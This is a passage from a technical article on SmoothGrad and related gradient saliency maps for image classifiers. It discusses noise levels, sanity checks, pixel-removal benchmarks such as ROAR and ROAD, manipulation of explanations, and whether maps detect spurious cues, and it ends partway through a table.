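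Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, which depends on how close the pixel is to either end of the range. At the recommended setting,

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / 2.24.

A mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, and a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045. At most 2.5% of any pixel's noisy values then fall outside the range.

AdaptGrad adds no noise to a pixel that is fully black or white. For a black ball on a white background, every σᵢ would be zero and the AdaptGrad map would be the raw gradient map. For handwritten digits on a black background, the two maps would be nearly the same. The AdaptGrad map is also no longer exactly the gradient of an averaged score, because changing the image now changes the noise too, and the average of the gradients leaves out that change.

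The objection is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues measure how often values leave the range, not how much those values alter the map. They infer the effect from AdaptGrad's cleaner maps, although AdaptGrad changes more than the out-of-range values. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, its average noise level is 0.11, little more than half of the 0.2 they use for SmoothGrad. A fairer test would compare AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 0.11, or with a version of SmoothGrad that resets out-of-range values to black or white. Some of the specks they show after averaging over 100 copies may also be sampling error. Even with every value in range, the copies wouldn't look like photographs, because they would still be covered in static.

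### Each noise level gives a different map

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the role of σ in terms of frequencies. They treat the score as a function of a pixel's value and write that function as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. These are different from the waves that FORGrad filters, which run across the image.

Taking a derivative multiplies a wave's height by 2πν, where ν is the number of cycles the wave completes between black and white, so fast waves grow the most. Averaging over noise multiplies the height by e^(−2π²σ²ν²), which suppresses fast waves. The table shows the combined effect on waves that start at equal height.

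| Cycles between black and white | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.01 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 63 | 52 | practically 0 |
| 80 | 503 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

The ripple in the earlier example has about 80 cycles. In the raw gradient, a wave with 80 cycles counts 80 times as much as a one-cycle wave of the same height, so a ripple too small to matter can dominate the map. SmoothGrad responds most strongly to waves with about 0.16/σ cycles, which is 16 cycles at σ = 0.01 and one cycle at σ = 0.15. At the recommended noise levels, the map therefore reflects only broad trends across the pixel's range.

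Mehrpanah and colleagues then prove that SmoothGrad-Squared maps can contradict each other as σ changes. They suppose that all pixels contribute equally overall, but that each contributes at a single frequency. In their model, a pixel with frequency ν has a brightness proportional to

ν²·e^(−8π²σ²ν²).

If one pixel has a frequency of 1 and another has a frequency of 4, their values at σ = 0.02 are 0.97 and 9.7, so the second is ten times as bright. At σ = 0.1 their values are 0.45 and 0.00005, and the second is no longer visible. The first becomes the brighter of the two at a σ of about 0.05.

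The formula does not reliably describe squared maps. It predicts that noise removes fast waves, but the rippled pixel keeps a mean squared slope of 13.5 however large σ becomes. The derivation squares a weighted sum of slopes, in which positive and negative slopes can cancel, when it should add up the weighted squares. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that treating the network's response as linear is a strong assumption.

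Their conclusion is still correct, and the steep ramp proves it. A pixel with S = x has a squared slope of 1 at every noise level. The ramp pixel at 0.8 has an average squared slope below 0.0001 at σ = 0.05 and about 18 at σ = 0.15, so it is dimmer than the first pixel at σ = 0.05 and brighter at σ = 0.15. The order can also reverse in signed maps. A pixel with S = x/2 has a value of 0.5 at every noise level, while the ramp pixel's value is 0.36 at σ = 0.15 and 0.81 at σ = 0.3.

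A small change to the ramp pixel has no effect on the score and a large one does, so the two maps don't strictly contradict each other. Each is correct about changes of a particular size. A contradiction arises when someone reads either map as showing a pixel's importance in general, or picks the σ whose map looks best.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to avoid picking σ by eye. The first chooses the noise level whose range of frequencies best matches the network's. For one photograph it selected 0.5, well above the usual 10% to 20%, though the scales aren't quite comparable because they blend the image with noise instead of simply adding it. The second, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over all noise levels from 0 to 1. Both methods give one repeatable map per image, but averaging over σ hides whether a pixel is bright because of small changes or large ones. A companion map,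 ArgLens, keeps that information by showing the noise level at which each pixel is brightest.

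## Do smoothed maps find the pixels a network needs?

There is no good evidence that ordinary SmoothGrad maps find the pixels a network needs better than raw gradients do. In a large pixel-removal test, SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient, and both did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Two variants that discard the gradient's sign, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. But a randomly placed rectangle, which uses no information about the network, also does very well in this kind of test.

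### Tidy maps from untrained networks

A map can look tidy without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares saliency maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and some look strikingly alike. It also offers an explanation for the resemblance, using a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum.

A smaller version of that network slides an untrained filter with weights 1, −2 and 0.5 along a row of six pixels with an edge in the middle.

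| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The filter outputs −0.05, 0.3, −1.1 and −0.4 at its four positions. ReLU passes only the 0.3, so only pixels 2, 3 and 4 have a nonzero gradient. The map marks only the edge, although the network is untrained. Very light noise rarely switches any of the four units on or off, so SmoothGrad gives nearly the same map.

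### Random weights and shuffled labels

The sanity checks test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the weight test, described in the first section, the raw gradient map changed visibly when random weights replaced the trained ones, which the paper counts as a pass. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by also blocking negative gradients at every ReLU unit, failed. For an X-ray from a set used to estimate children's bone age, its maps from a trained Inception v4 and from one with random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

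For the other check, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing that helps with new images. Its raw gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps both differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The paper also charts SmoothGrad's results in the weight test, but its text includes no conclusion about them. In a linear network, the plain gradient map and the SmoothGrad map both consist of the weights, so both change completely when the weights do.

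A method can pass these checks without identifying which pixels matter. For example, one that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because new weights would give an unrelated map. The checks can expose a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but they can't show whether SmoothGrad ranks pixels better than the raw gradient.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether failing the check shows that a method is flawed. Its experiments used networks trained to label only one of several objects in an image. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed this version because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, any method that emphasises edges will highlight that object, whether or not the network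 has been trained. The raw gradient passed both versions of the check.

### Deletion and insertion

Pixel-removal tests address the question more directly because they change the pixels and measure how the network responds. To compute a deletion score, we replace pixels with a fixed value such as black, starting with the brightest in the map, and run the network after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

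The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows what kind of map scores well under deletion. I use its class score instead of a probability and divide the area by the number of steps.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | Score at the start and after each deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0 | 0.525 |
| Contribution | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.6, −0.3, −0.6, −0.6, 0 | −0.3 |

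The ranking by contribution wins easily because blacking out a pixel measures its contribution relative to black. If deleted pixels turned white instead, the best order would start with pixel 3, which is last in the contribution ranking.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared rankings of saliency methods under nine replacements. Deletion rankings depended too heavily on the replacement to be reliable, on both ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were more stable, though they varied more on the transformer than on ResNet50.

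As with sufficient input subsets, the network may be reacting to an image unlike any it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

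### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the whole collection with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered collection, five per removal level.
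4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. The further it falls, the better the map.
5. Compare the result with that of a random ranking.

The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on ImageNet, in percent.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
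| Raw gradient | 72.9 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 66.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 60.3 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 57.5 | 39.2 | 30.1 | 10.4 |

Hooker and colleagues report that removing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient did less damage than removing random ones. Removing those ranked highest by ordinary SmoothGrad did even less damage, while removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad did far more.

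### Signs again

The poor result for SmoothGrad comes at least partly from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, in which new networks were given only the highest-ranked pixels. The next table compares new networks given only the lowest-ranked tenth of each image with others given only the highest-ranked tenth. With whole images, accuracy was 84.5% on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, and 66.7% on Birdsnap, a set of photographs of birds.

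| Ranking | Food-101, lowest tenth | Food-101, highest tenth | Birdsnap, lowest tenth | Birdsnap, highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 68.1% | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Raw gradient | 78.4% | 78.8% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% | 73.1% | 12.4% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 74.2% | 9.2% | 55.0% |

With SmoothGrad, the "least important" tenth of the pixels was as useful as the "most important" tenth, and the network was almost as accurate with either as with the whole image. This makes sense if the ranking used signed values, because pixels with large positive gradients then come first and pixels with large negative gradients come last, although the score is equally sensitive to both. Deleting the top 90% leaves the most negative tenth, which probably also lies mostly on the bird.

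Hooker and colleagues note that squaring a map ranks its pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. Once squared, the raw gradient did slightly better than the random ranking. A fair test of smoothing would average the signed gradients and then take absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues did for ImageNet, but the results table doesn't include this combination. Hooker and colleagues also averaged only 15 noisy copies per image, fewer than the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient.

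The sign doesn't fully explain the improvement, because squaring a single map helped only slightly, while averaging 15 squared maps helped enormously. Mehrpanah and colleagues, who recommend squaring on theoretical grounds, say their own removal tests support this. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left explaining this difference to future work.

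### Differences of a third of a percentage point

In 2019, Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR and the area over it for the reverse test. Lower is better in both columns.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|
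| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient by 0.0032 in the first column, which corresponds to an average accuracy difference of about a third of a percentage point. Each figure comes from 15 networks, three at each of five removal levels, and the table gives no measure of spread. If a single network's accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two averages of 15 has a standard error of about s√(2/15), or 0.37s. A difference of 0.32 points is at least twice that only if s is below about 0.44. Woerl and colleagues found accuracies spread over as much as two points among 30 copies of one network, which suggests a similar s, though they used other images.

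The differences are therefore too small to rank the methods. SmoothGrad was slightly better than random in one column and slightly worse in the other, as we would expect if there were no real difference. The maps also came from a single original network, and training it from another random start would have given different maps.

The results may also be close because most pixels in the standard maps were tied. Kim and colleagues say they kept only the brightest values in these maps for their numerical comparisons, to match the sparsity of RectGrad. If they did this for the removal test and kept 5%, as elsewhere in the paper, the other 95% of pixels were tied at zero. Even in the smallest removal, at least half of the removed pixels would then have come from these ties, so the map would have had little influence on the result. RectGrad's advantage of more than ten points in the second column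 is too large to be chance, but the other objections in this section apply to it too.

### What retraining can't detect

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in an image after the removal. A faithful map can fail that test, and an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, which they use to support retraining, shows how. Each data point has 16 inputs,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

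where the label depends on whether z is positive, η is a disturbance shared by all the inputs, and ε is independent noise. Only four entries of a are non-zero, so only four inputs contain any information about the label. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other twelve first.

When they removed the twelve uninformative inputs without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it fell only once they began removing the four informative inputs. They conclude that a bad ranking wrongly scores well without retraining, and that retraining correctly exposes it.

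But the twelve inputs are suppressors, like the second pixel in the haze example. The original classifier became less accurate without them because it used them to subtract η. A map that highlighted them would be faithful but would get the worst possible ROAR score.

Redundant pixels cause a similar problem. If a network recognises gazelles by their horns and we remove the horns from every image, a new network can learn to use the legs and be just as accurate, even though the map that picked out the horns was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that pixels can be redundant and that the retrained network is a different one. They suggest testing at several removal levels, so that accuracy drops sharply once all the redundant pixels are gone.

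### Removal without retraining

A retrained network can also predict the label from the positions of the deleted pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area, rather than the values of the pixels in it, strongly affects the results of removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each deleted pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the deleted area harder to recognise and the image more natural. Because ROAD doesn't retrain the network, it uses up to 99% less computation and tests the same network that is being explained.

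ROAD's main effect on the rankings is to make different versions of the removal test agree more often. They had disagreed badly before. In the Birdsnap and Food-101 results above, SmoothGrad is the best of the five rankings if we keep the highest-ranked tenth of pixels and the worst if we keep the lowest-ranked tenth. Rong and colleagues rightly count greater consistency as an improvement, but tests can also agree because they share a bias.

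### A rectangle that beats the gradient

One such bias favours maps that remove pixels in large blocks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) ran ROAR on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, with two rankings that don't depend on the network. One removed random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

| Removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
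|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can still recognise the bird when scattered pixels are missing. A large rectangle removes most of the bird. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is an excellent explanation. With 90% of the pixels removed, it led to a lower accuracy than the 9.2% that VarGrad reached on Birdsnap, though the two experiments used different photographs and training.

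Song and colleagues then blurred finished saliency maps slightly, with a Gaussian filter of one pixel. They compared nine kinds of map on three image collections at three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. They also measured how sharply the masks varied between neighbouring pixels. In each collection and at each removal level, this measure alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among the kinds of map. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10 similarly raised its ROAR performance to about the level of the two best methods.

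As Song and colleagues argue, blurring can't add information about the network, because the filter's only input is the finished map. But blurring can still make a ranking more accurate by removing random error, just as the average of ten thermometer readings is more accurate than a single reading even though averaging adds no information. An improvement after blurring therefore doesn't by itself prove that the test is biased. The random rectangle is much stronger evidence of bias, because it contains no information about the network.

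The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is hard to interpret because they may identify the pixels that matter, or they may simply remove compact areas that tend to contain the object. Applying each image's VarGrad mask to a different image could help separate these explanations, since it would keep the masks' shapes but remove their match to the network's response. If accuracy still fell almost as far as it does with the matching masks, the shapes would explain most of VarGrad's gain.

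### When smoothing must help

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) takes a theoretical approach and proves that smoothing can make a map both more stable and more faithful. Its measure of unfaithfulness, called infidelity, is the error we make when we use the map to predict the effect of a change I to the image:

infidelity = E[ (I·M(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))² ].

The average covers whatever changes the user cares about. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map across all images within a set distance of the original.

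A smoothed map's sensitivity is never larger than the average sensitivity of the raw maps at the noisy copies, because the average of several changes can't be longer than their average length.

Infidelity falls only under certain assumptions, and writing out the error shows why. Let D(x) = S(x) − S(x − I) be the true effect of the change, and let e(z) = I·M(z) − D(z) be the error of the raw map at a noisy copy z. With unlimited copies, the error of the smoothed map is

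I·M̂(x) − D(x) = E[e(z)] + E[D(z) − D(x)].

The errors at the copies must therefore partly cancel, and the change I must have about the same effect on the copies as on the original image. If both conditions hold, the smoothed map's infidelity is lower than the average infidelity of the raw maps at the copies. It may not be lower than the infidelity of the raw map at x, which might happen to be a good map.

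The rippled pixel from the previous section, with S = x + 0.01·sin(500x), satisfies both conditions if we lower it by 0.1. The score actually falls by between 0.08 and 0.12. The raw gradient predicts anything from a rise of 0.4 to a fall of 0.6, depending on where the pixel's value lies on the ripple. SmoothGrad predicts a fall of 0.1. Smoothing therefore reduces the average squared error from about 0.125 to at most 0.0004.

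If we lower the same pixel by only 0.0001, the raw gradient is now almost exactly right, while SmoothGrad can be wrong by a factor of six. The errors of the raw maps are tiny, but the change affects each copy differently, so the second condition fails.

The peaked pixel, S = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², violates the first condition. If it is mid-grey and we lower it by 0.5, the raw map's error is −1 at every noisy copy. Averaging the copies therefore cancels none of the error, and the infidelity is 1 with or without smoothing.

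Loosely stated, the paper also shows that if a map changes much faster than the network's output around an image, the map's infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. In an appendix, it reports that adversarial training makes gradient maps less sensitive and more faithful by these measures. But we can't tell from the theorem whether SmoothGrad helps on a given photograph, because that depends on the network and on which changes to the image we care about. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that averaging over a region can also drastically reduce faithfulness.

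### Vision transformers

Recent benchmarks haven't settled the comparison for newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026, is the most direct one. It compares 13 methods, including the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, on one convolutional network and seven networks that use some form of transformer. The methods' rankings on the convolutional network did not reliably hold on the other seven, so the ROAR results for ResNet50 are a poor guide to how the methods rank on transformers.

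One of the benchmark's two faithfulness measures removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls further for sets that the map shows as brighter. The methods scored almost the same on this measure, so either they are about equally faithful or the measure isn't sensitive enough to show a difference. The benchmark also tested how well the maps locate the object. Methods that scored high when the map's peak only had to fall inside a box around the object scored much lower against its exact outline. Gradient-based maps got worse on Swin, a transformer that processes the image in separate windows, which the researchers attribute to the windows.

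Other papers from 2026 propose new methods and use older ones only for comparison. *DAVE* (2026) compares its method for transformers with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not with the raw gradient, so the comparison can't show what smoothing adds. *Learn to Rank* (2026) evaluates maps of two vision transformers with insertion, deletion and two other removal tests, all without retraining.

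Muzellec and colleagues (2024) still provide the clearest comparison for a transformer. Before any filtering, SmoothGrad scored 0.02 higher than the raw gradient, and VarGrad scored 0.07 higher. SmoothGrad's lead is small, given that the score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

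## When is smoothing the right choice?

Smoothing is the right choice when a reader wants to know how the class score responds to changes about as large as the added noise. For much smaller changes, the raw gradient is enough. Neither kind of map can prove that a network relies on the object in a photograph. Smoothed maps are harder to manipulate than raw ones and have helped people predict a classifier's output in some tasks, but there is little evidence that they help people find faults they haven't been warned about.

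### Small changes and visible ones

Someone who studies adversarial weakness needs the raw gradient. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by a tiny amount r. The most damaging choice is to darken every pixel with a positive derivative and brighten every pixel with a negative one, which lowers the score by about

r · Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|.

Every speck adds to this sum, whether or not it matters for visible changes. For example, the rippled pixel from the section on averaging, S = x + 0.01·sin(500x), can have a derivative of 6. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.01 reduces that to 1, so it understates the pixel's contribution to the attack by a factor of six.

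A single raw gradient map covers only the first step of an attack, because the gradient changes as the image does. Attackers therefore recompute it after every step. For CIFAR-10, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used an attack with 40 steps of 0.01 that kept each pixel within 0.1 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The smoothed gradient often describes the effect of visible changes on the score better than the raw gradient does. In the classifier whose score is the maximum of the evidence from a gazelle's horns, 0.95, and from its legs, 0.93, the raw gradient is 1 for the horns and 0 for the legs. With noise of 0.15 on both, the horns have the higher value in 54% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed gradient is 0.54 for the horns and 0.46 for the legs. If we raise and lower each piece of evidence by 0.15 and average the effects, the score changes by 0.57 per unit for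 the horns and 0.43 for the legs, which is much closer to the smoothed gradient than to the raw one.

SmoothGrad adds noise to each pixel independently, so it almost never darkens thousands of neighbouring pixels together, as a shadow falling across the gazelle would. A map made with σ = 0.15 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a shadow, even one that darkens each pixel by 0.15.

### Classifiers that average over noise

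Some classifiers average over noise to make predictions. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and combines the outputs, which makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small perturbation changes the label. If it combines them by averaging class scores, SmoothGrad with the same σ estimates the classifier's own gradient, and the only error comes from sampling.

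SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed classifier only if both average the same quantity. Randomised smoothing usually counts votes, where each noisy copy of the image votes for one label. A vote is either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero except at a jump, and averaging the gradients of the class score gives the gradient of the average score instead of the vote share. The covariance formula of Agarwal and colleagues still works because it needs no derivatives. It measures how votes for the label vary with the noise in each pixel, but it needs far more noisy copies than SmoothGrad does.

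*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, applies the same idea to the maps. The method turns each map into a simple marking of pixels, smooths the markings over noisy copies of the image, and certifies which pixels keep their marking when the image changes by up to a set distance. It works with any way of making maps. The certificates are useful against manipulation, but they guarantee only stability, so the method could also certify the output of an edge detector that ignored the network.

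### Does the network look at the animal?

Developers sometimes want a saliency map to show that their network relies on the gazelle and not the grass. The direct test is to put the gazelle on other backgrounds and measure the score. A map can't establish this, because it can highlight places where a signal could have been, as it did with the null block in BlockMNIST. The grass may also be dark only because the network's response to it is saturated. Smoothing makes the map more persuasive without fixing either problem.

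*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives some evidence that these properties do not always improve together. In experiments with a known shortcut, it examines training methods that use explanations to steer networks away from shortcuts. One method could make networks more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground, while lowering the fidelity score of their maps. Other methods improved the plausibility of the maps more consistently than their fidelity. Supplementary results for vision transformers support the same conclusion. The paper also warns that a high fidelity score shows only that a map captures how the network currently decides, which may still be the wrong way.

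### Checks to make before trusting a smoothed map

It is better to choose σ before looking at any maps, basing it on the question being asked, for example on the amount of noise in a particular camera. A person who tries several noise levels and keeps the map that looks right is partly choosing the answer. If each of five settings had an independent 20% chance of highlighting the gazelle by accident, at least one would do so 67% of the time. Maps at similar noise levels resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the problem remains. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against adjusting settings until a map shows what the user thinks it should. Bacha and George mention that SmoothGrad can make their maps "more visually appealing", which is a good reason to use it in an illustration, though a map's appeal is not evidence that it is correct.

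The next step is to run the network on the noisy copies and count how many keep the original label. If most of them lose it, the averaged map mainly describes how the network handles noise. It also helps to record the class score, which can fall a long way before the label changes. If too many copies lose the label, lowering σ is better than discarding those copies, because the average over the rest is no longer the gradient of a smoothed score. A few lost labels are acceptable, because a saturated pixel shows up in the averaged map only if some copies reach the region where the score falls.

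Then split the copies into two halves, make a map from each, and compute the correlation r between the signed maps. If the two differ only by sampling error, the expected correlation between two maps that each use all the copies is

2r / (1 + r).

If two maps made from 25 copies each have a correlation of 0.6, two maps made from 50 copies each should have a correlation of 0.75. A low correlation means that many specks come from the random draw, so more copies will help.

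Averaging more copies won't help if the map depends on the noise level σ, so it also helps to make maps at half and twice the chosen σ. A pixel that stays bright in all three maps probably has a steady effect. One that appears only at the highest σ may be saturated, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. A published map that changes a lot with σ should be labeled with the value used.

The final check is to change the highlighted pixels and measure how much the score changes. A map can pass every other check and still mislead, because feature leakage is stable across noise levels and random draws. The changes should be of the kind and size that the question concerns. The test should also include changes to regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, since removing a random rectangle can lower the score a lot.

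### A worked case: a planted mark

Suppose someone pasted a 3-by-3-pixel mark into the corner of some training photographs, and a classifier learned to respond to it. Let m be the average brightness of those nine pixels. The class score rises by 4 as m goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and is flat outside that range. Each background pixel, with brightness x, adds a ripple of 0.01·sin(500x) to the score, which is too small to matter.

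If the mark is mid-grey, m is 0.5 and the score is on the slope. Its derivative there is 20 with respect to m, and so 20/9, or about 2.2, with respect to each pixel in the mark. The derivative for a background pixel is anywhere from −5 to 5, with an average size of 3.2. If the mark is nearly white, m is 0.9 and the derivative for each of its pixels is zero.

| Measurement | Grey mark (m = 0.5) | White mark (m = 0.9) | Typical background |
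|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15, 50 copies | 2.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3-by-3 average of the raw gradient, at the centre of the mark | 2.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fall in score when nine pixels turn black | 2 | 4 | less than 0.1 |

In the raw map, the grey mark is hard to see among brighter specks. SmoothGrad makes it visible because averaging over noisy copies of the input cancels the ripples but preserves the response to the mark. The remaining background variation is sampling error.

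The spatial filter helps less. It makes the centre of the mark brighter than a typical background pixel, but about 6% of the background, or some 3,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, is still brighter than the mark. A filter 15 pixels wide would dilute the mark to 0.09 and lose it in the background. The order of operations matters here too, because taking absolute values before filtering turns the background an even grey of about 3.2 and the mark into a slightly darker spot.

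None of the maps highlights the white mark, although it has twice the effect on the score. SmoothGrad misses it because independent noise largely averages out over the nine pixels. Noise of 0.15 in each pixel moves m by only 0.15/√9 = 0.05, so the slope is six standard deviations away and almost no noisy copy reaches it. For a one-pixel mark, the slope would be only two standard deviations away, so SmoothGrad can miss a saturated mark because the mark is large. Blacking out the mark reveals its effect immediately, but only if someone thinks to test that corner.

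A photograph without the mark doesn't help either. If the corner is dark, with m = 0.1, the score is also flat near that value, so all three maps leave the corner dark. None of them shows that adding the mark would raise the score by 4.

### Maps that someone has manipulated

An attacker can change a raw gradient map almost at will without visibly changing the image. Moving the rippled pixel's value by at most 0.0063, or 1.6 grey levels, can set its derivative anywhere between −4 and 6, while the score changes by less than 0.03. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.01 still gives a derivative of 1.

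Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did this to real networks. They picked pairs of ImageNet photographs at random, made a map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. Let z be the altered image, x the original, h the map, h_t the target map and g the network's output. They used gradient descent to minimise

‖h(z) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(z) − g(x)‖²,

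where γ sets how strongly the method penalises a change in the output. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece, which gives this search nothing to follow. They therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

The attack worked on VGG16 for six kinds of map, with 100 images for each. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat. The attack also worked on three other convolutional networks.

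This is good evidence that a raw gradient map can change completely while the network's output hardly changes. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because an optimiser searched for the images over hundreds of steps or more.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested two defences: SmoothGrad, and replacing ReLU with softplus when computing the map. They prove that for a one-layer network, softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with nearly Gaussian noise. A unit near its threshold is on in some noisy copies and off in others, so its average slope lies between 0 and 1, like the slope of softplus. In deeper networks the two methods produced similar-looking maps, but softplus needs only one backward pass.

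Both defences, SmoothGrad and softplus, brought the map of a manipulated image back towards the original. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map instead. In 100 such attacks on each kind of map, the smoothed maps generally ended up less like the attacker's target than the unsmoothed ones did. For most methods, the attacks on softplus maps used fewer steps, which may have made that defence look more effective than it is. The attack on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500 steps, as many as the attack on the raw gradient.

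Smoothing offers less protection against someone who controls the network. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined on the surface of realistic images can be extended to all other images with freely chosen derivatives at right angles to that surface. A dishonest developer could therefore change the saliency maps of ordinary photographs without changing how the network labels them. Noisy copies lie off the surface, where the developer can choose the network's behaviour, so averaging over them can still produce a misleading map.

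### What the stability costs

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a map's robustness depends on the network's. A robust network has robust maps without smoothing. For other networks, smoothing makes maps strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs.

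This seems to contradict *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, which proves that smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. Both can be true because, as in the rippled pixel example, smoothing makes a map better at predicting some changes and worse at predicting others.

The choice of measure can also decide the result in advance. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* reports that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable across training runs but less faithful. It defines faithfulness as closeness to the raw gradient map, so the raw map is perfect by definition, as with the explanation gap. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a different stabilising method, which slightly lowered the scores of some maps on conventional faithfulness measures but greatly raised scores on measures that also include noisy versions of the input. The paper suggests that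 unstabilised maps may do well on the conventional measures by fitting artefacts.

Smoothing is usually worthwhile for a user worried about manipulation, even though it makes the saliency map less accurate about the effects of tiny changes. It is a poor choice for a researcher who wants to know where the network is vulnerable to those changes.

### Finding a cue that nobody knows about

Many people use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use by planting a tag, a stripe or a background blur in one class of training images. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet50, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

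To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. Then they compared maps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The table gives their results for the tag. A "tag-only map" highlights only the tag.

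| Images | Map | Reliant network: similarity to tag-only map | Normal network: similarity to tag-only map | Images without the tag: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
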